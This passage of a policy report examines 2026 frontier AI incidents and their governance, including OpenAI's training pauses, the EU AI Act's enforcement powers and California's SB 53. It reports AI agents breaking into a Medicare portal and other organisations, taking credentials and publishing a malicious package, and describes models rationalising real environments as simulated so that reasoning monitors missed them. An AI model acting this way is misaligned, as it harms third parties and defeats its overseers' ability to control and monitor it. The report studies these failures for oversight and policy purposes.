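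Later that month, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. That was just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter requirements. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position and that it acted without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without any live internet access.

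OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI had praised the original Astra for improving in this respect, so a safety result for one version may not hold for the next.

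| OpenAI's action | Did its framework compel it? |
|---|---|
| Two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack | No. OpenAI had not designated any model Critical |
| Stricter controls on Astra from 7 August | Yes, in general terms, because models forecast to reach Critical need extra safeguards. OpenAI chose the controls |
| Holding back the largest run until 28 August | Unclear. The halt rule doesn't say whether it applies when OpenAI merely cannot rule out Critical |
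| Adequate safeguards before Astra's release | Yes, but OpenAI judged what was adequate |
| Limits on Astra's cyber functions | No. Restricted access is one of several ways to meet the requirement |
| Pause in September | Only in part. Evidence that safeguards are failing requires a review, and OpenAI decided how much to stop |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, if OpenAI found the safeguards inadequate. Otherwise the decision was discretionary |

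OpenAI's two broadest pauses were largely discretionary, so the company did more than a narrow reading of its framework required. But the chief executive, or a designee, can accept any residual risk and release a model, even without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. Under the framework, only the board can reverse that decision and keep a pause in place.

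## Incidents: returning later findings to the loop

A developer decides to release a model based on what its testers know at the time, and that knowledge goes out of date. Users connect the model to new tools, give it tasks that nobody tested and build better scaffolding. Developers also run unreleased models inside the company, sometimes without the filters that protect the public versions. An incident can therefore reveal something that every earlier test missed. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale for much the same reason.

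An incident can reopen an earlier decision only if someone notices it and works out its cause. The developer then has to tell the people affected and the relevant authority, reassess whether the model has crossed a threshold, and change or withdraw the model if necessary. Two cases from 2026 show how long this can take. Both came to light after the July attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old records.

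The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Step | OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal | Anthropic's breaches of three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 18 June | April for the earliest |
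| The developer notices | By 12 August, up to 55 days later | 24 July, about three to four months after the earliest |
| The developer tells those affected | 10 September, at least 29 days after noticing | 27 July, three days after noticing |
| The news goes further | Australia's cyber agency learns on 15 September | Anthropic publishes an account on 30 July |

### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent had been asked to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency in Australia, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The task had nothing to do with hacking, so a company that looked for dangerous cyber behaviour only in its cyber evaluations would have missed the breach.

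OpenAI's security team found the breach during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. Almost a month later, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would now notify people even when it had only partial information.

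The delay left a known flaw open on a government server. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. OpenAI held its information for roughly 70 times that long.

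The government was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which Services Australia checked once a day, and staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A duty to report is of limited use unless the recipient has staff ready to read reports and act on them.

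OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, about three weeks after learning of the Medicare breach and before Australia had heard about it. Even if the agent ran on a model unrelated to Astra, the breach was evidence about how well OpenAI could monitor its agents. Outsiders judging the release didn't have that evidence.

The changes Kwon described at the hearing mostly concerned monitoring and notification. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unintended ways. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also searching its records back to November 2025. The search costs more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI has notified more than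 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. These measures should shorten the next delay, but they don't include a new judgement about whether any model has crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

Anthropic moved much faster once it began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into an organisation and stopped when it identified its target as real.

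The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. Victims can't be relied on to start the process, so the developer or an outside evaluator running its own tests has to. The UK AI Security Institute did so on 4 August, when it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the Institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this incident as separate from the other three.

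In July, Anthropic thought its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (a model behaving as its developer intends). It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated, Anthropic concluded that they had believed what they were told.

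After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own account. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

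The cause of the incident determines which decision to reopen. If the only fault was an open internet connection, the company has to fix its test environment. If the model tends to explain away signs of real harm, the company also has to reconsider the checks that cleared the model for release. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted boundaries.

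In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. Still, a developer could turn an incident into a test like this and run it on every later model.

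OpenAI waited for facts and left others exposed, while Anthropic published within a week and got part of the explanation wrong. Anthropic's mistake was easier to repair because the people affected can act on an early warning before anyone knows the cause, and the developer can correct its explanation later.

### What the companies had to report

At the Australian inquiry, both companies acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice create reporting duties, but each covers a limited set of events.

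| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
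| Deadline for first report | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
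| Later reports | No fixed schedule | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Based on the published facts, none of either company's incidents was a reportable event under the law. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

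The Mythos 5 incident comes closest to fitting one of the law's categories, the one on deception. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but the monitors missed this incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. However, the category covers only deceptive techniques directed at the developer, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. A model that misleads a monitor because its own reasoning is biased probably falls outside this category.

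The European code is a better fit because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. A five-day deadline starting when Anthropic identified the breaches would have expired on 29 July, the day before it published its account. In that account, Anthropic describes notifying the evaluation partner and the three organisations, but no regulator. For OpenAI, the same deadline would have expired by 17 August, 24 days before the email to Services Australia.

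It is doubtful that the European deadline applied, especially to OpenAI. The duties behind the code concern models on the European market, while the Medicare agent ran on an unreleased model and attacked an Australian agency. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor, so OpenAI could also argue that it wasn't "serious". Anthropic would have a weaker argument because it released Opus 4.7 and the model took credentials from a real company, but it could still dispute whether the incident was serious enough. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a developer to tell the victim, although other laws may require it when personal data is involved.

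The two sets of rules also differ on what happens after a report. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company responds to critical safety incidents, but lets the company decide what the response is. The law therefore required no new risk assessment in either case unless the company's own framework did. The European code can require a developer to update its risk assessment if a serious incident or near miss materially weakens the case that the model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic's revised explanation seems to meet that condition, at least for Mythos 5, because it undermined the checks Anthropic had relied on before release.

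*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A broader definition of such incidents would help. Australia's review of the Medicare breach recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting within set times for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). That wording would cover both companies' incidents without requiring an injury.

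Australia has accepted the recommendation, but the review creates no duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for the Medicare breach. Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

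A reporting deadline would have removed only part of OpenAI's delay. If OpenAI first noticed the breach on 12 August, 55 days had already passed, so a five-day deadline would have cut the total from 84 days to 60. A deadline that starts at discovery can also give a company a reason to search its records less carefully, since it has no duty to report what it hasn't found. Lawmakers can counter this by requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep records that inspectors can search. Australia also expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, which would make an honest search less risky.

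### Restricting or withdrawing a model

When an incident undermines the case for a release, the developer can remove a tool, tighten filters, limit access to trusted users, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. A company that hosts its own model can make these changes quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users found the model excessively flattering. Withdrawal is much less effective once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model.

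The right restriction depends on where the failure occurred. Anthropic's incidents happened during tests deliberately run without the cyber safeguards that its released models have. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of those released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. If so, withdrawing its public models would have done little to prevent a repeat, while stopping the evaluations removed the immediate danger. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without these safeguards.

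The Medicare agent was also internal, so a regulator that could only take products off the market could not have stopped it. An order would have had to cover the company's own use of the model, including the model's internet access and the runs in which it could use tools. An order to withdraw a public model still matters when the danger comes from users, and the US federal government showed that an outsider can impose a withdrawal when it suspended two Anthropic models.

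If the company alone decides when to end a restriction, it may do so once it has fixed the first cause it finds. A regulator could instead require evidence that the fix works and that the company has searched for similar incidents. That search needs checking too. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found the incident in August while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

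## European law: from a company's risk assessment to a public order

A regulator needs a legal right to see a company's records to check whether the company has searched them properly. The European Commission has had that right since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office, which supervises the developers of these models, can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can also require a developer to change or withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The duty these powers enforce is the weak point, because the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

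### What the law requires

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example to public health or security. The Commission's list of such risks includes chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

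Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the developer can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before the duties apply.

Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

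- Evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing.
- "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" that may come from developing, releasing or using it.
- Report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- Maintain "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

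The article sets no maximum level of risk. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote its safety chapter. A developer that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and one that doesn't must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Most of the relevant companies have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, a company specifies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and uses them to decide "whether or not to proceed" with a model's development, release or use. The criteria build on the risk tiers that companies write for themselves. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. This rule is stricter than many company policies because it covers training and internal use as well as release, but the company also decides which tier its model belongs in.

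The Code does limit this discretion. According to its Safety and Security chapter (2025), appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by a less advanced measure. If several of a company's rivals use a better filter, the AI Office can ask why the company doesn't. The Office has much less basis for objecting when the whole industry's methods are poor.

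### What the Commission must show at each step

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

| Power | What the Commission must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Documents and answers by a deadline |
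| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers are insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Access to the model, including its source code, for staff or independent experts |
| Measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; an order to mitigate also needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Mitigation, limits on sale, withdrawal or recall |
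| Fine (Article 101) | The company intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading information, refused access or ignored a required measure | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can easily justify a request for information. Before evaluating a model, it must consult a board of member states' representatives, but it doesn't need to suspect a breach. It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

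Article 93 lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but it doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission must therefore evaluate a model before ordering better safeguards against a systemic risk, although it can fine a company for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation. The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't mention an evaluation, but a company would probably challenge a recall ordered without one.

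These powers mainly concern the market, so they are poorly suited to incidents involving internal models, such as the Medicare breach. The article gives the Commission no express power to halt training or stop a company from using its own model. An order to mitigate might cover internal use, but a company could contest that.

A company can also settle a case by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the company later broke a commitment, it could be fined.

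The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or about eleven days' sales. Delaying a major release by several weeks could cost more, so losing access to the European market is probably the greater threat. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

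### A hypothetical model

Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its framework requires strong filters if the model at least doubles the share of novices who complete a harmless task that stands in for making a biological weapon. In the company's trial, 10% of novices succeed without the model and 18% succeed with it. The share rises by a factor of 1.8, which is less than double, so the company releases the model with basic filters.

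The AI Office asks for the trial data and then appoints outside experts to repeat the test with better elicitation. In their trial, 26% of novices who use the model succeed, which is 2.6 times the share of novices who succeed without it.

| Stage | Outcome | Does it depend on the company's own threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of systemic risk | The Article 55 duties apply | No |
| Decision to proceed | The company releases the model with basic filters | Yes. A threshold of 1.5 would have required strong filters |
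| Request for information | The Office gets the data and the reasons for the threshold | No |
| Evaluation | The experts find a ratio of 2.6 | No, although the result is easier to act on because it exceeds the company's threshold |
| Order to mitigate | The company must add strong filters | Partly. The legal test is serious concern, but the company can cite its threshold in its defence |
| Fine | The Commission must show intent or negligence | Largely. Following its own published criteria helps the company unless those criteria or its testing were plainly inadequate |

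The Commission's case would be much harder if the experts also found a ratio of 1.8. The company would have followed its own rules, so the Commission would have to argue that doubling was too lax a threshold. It could cite rivals' stricter thresholds or expert opinion on the likely harm, but it would have no official figure.

The Commission might do better to challenge the company's statistics, which it could do without disputing the threshold. If each group in the original trial had 100 people, the 95% range for the ratio would run from about 0.9 to 3.7. The result would be compatible with the model more than tripling a novice's chances, so the company could not claim to have shown that its model was below the threshold.

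### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July 2026, the Commission announced 38 more staff and a confidential tool for whistleblowers, as KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports.

Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them about their models' break-ins before going public in July, as Foo (2026) reported.

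The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date looks right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August.

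Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The second went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Most companies that received the first set may therefore have received no questions about dangerous capabilities.

In September the Commission began to speak more forcefully. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The article also reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Meanwhile, the Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026). Both efforts could provide evidence that doesn't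 come from the developers.

OpenAI had also filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews account without independent confirmation.

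On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

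Virkkunen called requests for information the usual first step and described opening investigations as a possibility, so the "investigation" reported in October seems to have consisted of questions. By early December the Commission had not publicly announced an Article 92 evaluation, an Article 93 measure or a fine against either company. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but the public record so far doesn't show that the Commission can get companies to do more than answer its questions.

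### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The incidents also exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply during testing. A Commission official agreed, but said the rules do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

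Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to cover some risks that arise before release. A company could reply that the article only applies to general-purpose models, and that the definition excludes models that have never been on the market. The exemption is a better defence for IM1, the internal model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, than for a released model that causes damage during a later test.

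Even if the Commission's view prevails, its powers will begin only after an escape. Under the lawyers' reading, the Commission would not have those powers even then. Companies do much of their riskiest testing before release. The Code's commitment to decide whether to proceed with development would still apply, but only to companies that chose to sign it.

### Who should define acceptable risk

Critics argue that the AI Office has been asked to police the companies' own standards. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes the Office as "enforcing against definitions it has little power over". One of its examples is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements alone could not have settled that decision, because it was a judgement about how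 much risk to accept.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* makes a similar criticism of the law itself. Developers must reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies by how much or how to measure the reduction. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use the full range of its powers.

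There is a good case for letting developers choose their own methods. They know their models best, and a test written into law could soon stop working, as METR's time-horizon test did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Martino Lena also thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong goal while the technology changes so quickly.

But this argument is about methods. A developer may know best how to test whether its model helps novices, but it has no special knowledge of how much danger the public should accept. The Commission could let companies choose their tests and still publish the largest increase in novices' success it would tolerate without strong filters. That figure would be hard to apply when trials are small, but in the hypothetical case the Commission would no longer have to start by arguing that the company's threshold was too lax.

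Martino Lena proposes a more modest measure, a public list of the points where developers make value judgements. Companies would have to record and explain their choice at each point, so the AI Office could compare those choices and challenge the outliers. A careless company could still make a bad choice, but it would have to disclose it.

### EU teams inside the laboratories

Hungary wants public officials involved before a company makes its decision. In October it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would take part in development and testing, and assess the risks. The team could slow or stop development of a model it considered dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough.

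Finland and Estonia have called for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Such a capacity would strengthen the Commission's existing power to run evaluations.

The Hungarian team would have much more authority than the METR staff at Anthropic. Its power to stop development would go beyond the express terms of Article 93, and so would probably require new legislation. Staffing would also be a problem, because putting a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, in each of five companies would take 30 people, equal to most of the AI Office's current safety unit.

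The EU also could not easily send officials into a laboratory in California. It could require companies to admit them as a condition of selling a model in Europe, but a company willing to give up or postpone European sales could refuse. Stopping its training would then be up to American authorities.

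## State laws in the United States: holding developers to their own frameworks

California's attorney general can sue a large AI developer for violating its own safety framework. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires these developers to follow their frameworks but largely lets them decide what the frameworks contain. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

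### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties apply to *large frontier developers*, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

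The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for safeguards.

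When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

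The attorney general enforces these duties through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Members of the public can't sue over a breach, but employees who work on critical safety risks can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. The official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) adds that large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company.

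If a company's tests show that its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the legal consequences depend on the company's framework.

| What the company does | Does it break SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Releases the model because its published threshold is far higher | No |
| Finds that the model has crossed its threshold and omits a safeguard the framework requires | Yes |
| Raises the threshold, publishes the change with a justification, then releases the model | No, unless it makes misleading statements |
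| Tells the public that the model didn't cross the threshold when it did | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |
| Skips outside testing | Only if the framework promised it |

The good-faith exception covers a company's statements but not its duty to follow its framework. A company that honestly misread its framework might therefore have a defence against a charge of misleading the public but still have broken the law by leaving out a safeguard.

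A company can easily change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. If it raised a threshold on 1 March and released a model on 2 March, the public might not see the new threshold until 31 March. The attorney general could argue that an unpublished change doesn't count, or that the release-day summary was misleading without it, but the text doesn't clearly settle this. A rule that no change takes effect until the company publishes it would close this gap.

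Developers can substantially revise their own frameworks. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and SB 53 required, at most, that the company publish the new text and a justification.

The penalty is also small for companies of this size. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum fine for the same company under European law would be about $600 million. The penalty's deterrent effect therefore depends largely on how many violations a court finds and how much the company fears the publicity.

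### Why California began with disclosure

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed. It would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut their models down, and it would have clarified their liability for harm (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

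Critics also objected that the bill provided no way to add other measures to its compute threshold as the technology changed, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 partly addresses this objection by having the state's technology department recommend new definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature would still have to adopt them.

After the veto, state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, described its approach as "trust but verify". Developers would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies would check their claims. But SB 53 left out the audits that would have done much of the checking. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's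 *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first release treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but took precautions because it could not rule out the possibility.

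The Midas Project, the watchdog that later argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack were Critical, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports both sides. When a model's cyber capability is High, the framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

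OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI interprets it as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company had explained this interpretation in the safety report published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in stand-in tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

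The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the relevant documents, didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI responded in opposite ways to its uncertainty about cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It added safeguards against attackers because it could not rule out High cyber capability. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it relied on the stand-in tests and left out the safeguards against misalignment. A consistent rule would have required both sets of safeguards, or a reason why doubt about autonomy was less dangerous.

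OpenAI's reading may still be what the framework's drafters intended. But if so, the company could very easily have amended the wording under SB 53 before the release. Instead, it explained its reading in the model's own safety report, which meant interpreting an unclear promise when one interpretation would have delayed the model's release.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no penalty or lawsuit over the release. A ruling for either side would have been useful, because other developers don't know whether a court would accept their own interpretation of an unclear framework. Contract law often resolves doubt against whoever wrote the text, but SB 53 doesn't include that rule.

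### A lawsuit under older laws

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

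IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, neither brought under SB 53. One rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. The other is that unsafe testing created a *public nuisance*, a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

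SB 53 would have been hard to use for this case because the attack did not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident, and the state would have had to show which promise in its framework OpenAI had broken. The older laws also allow remedies beyond fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

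The fines could be minor. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the fines would total $400,000. However, the court could count violations in other ways, and many of the incidents OpenAI reported may not have been cyberattacks.

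Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, thinks the suit could help because a judge could order better monitoring of agents, and the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) adds that the public may never see that account if the parties settle first.

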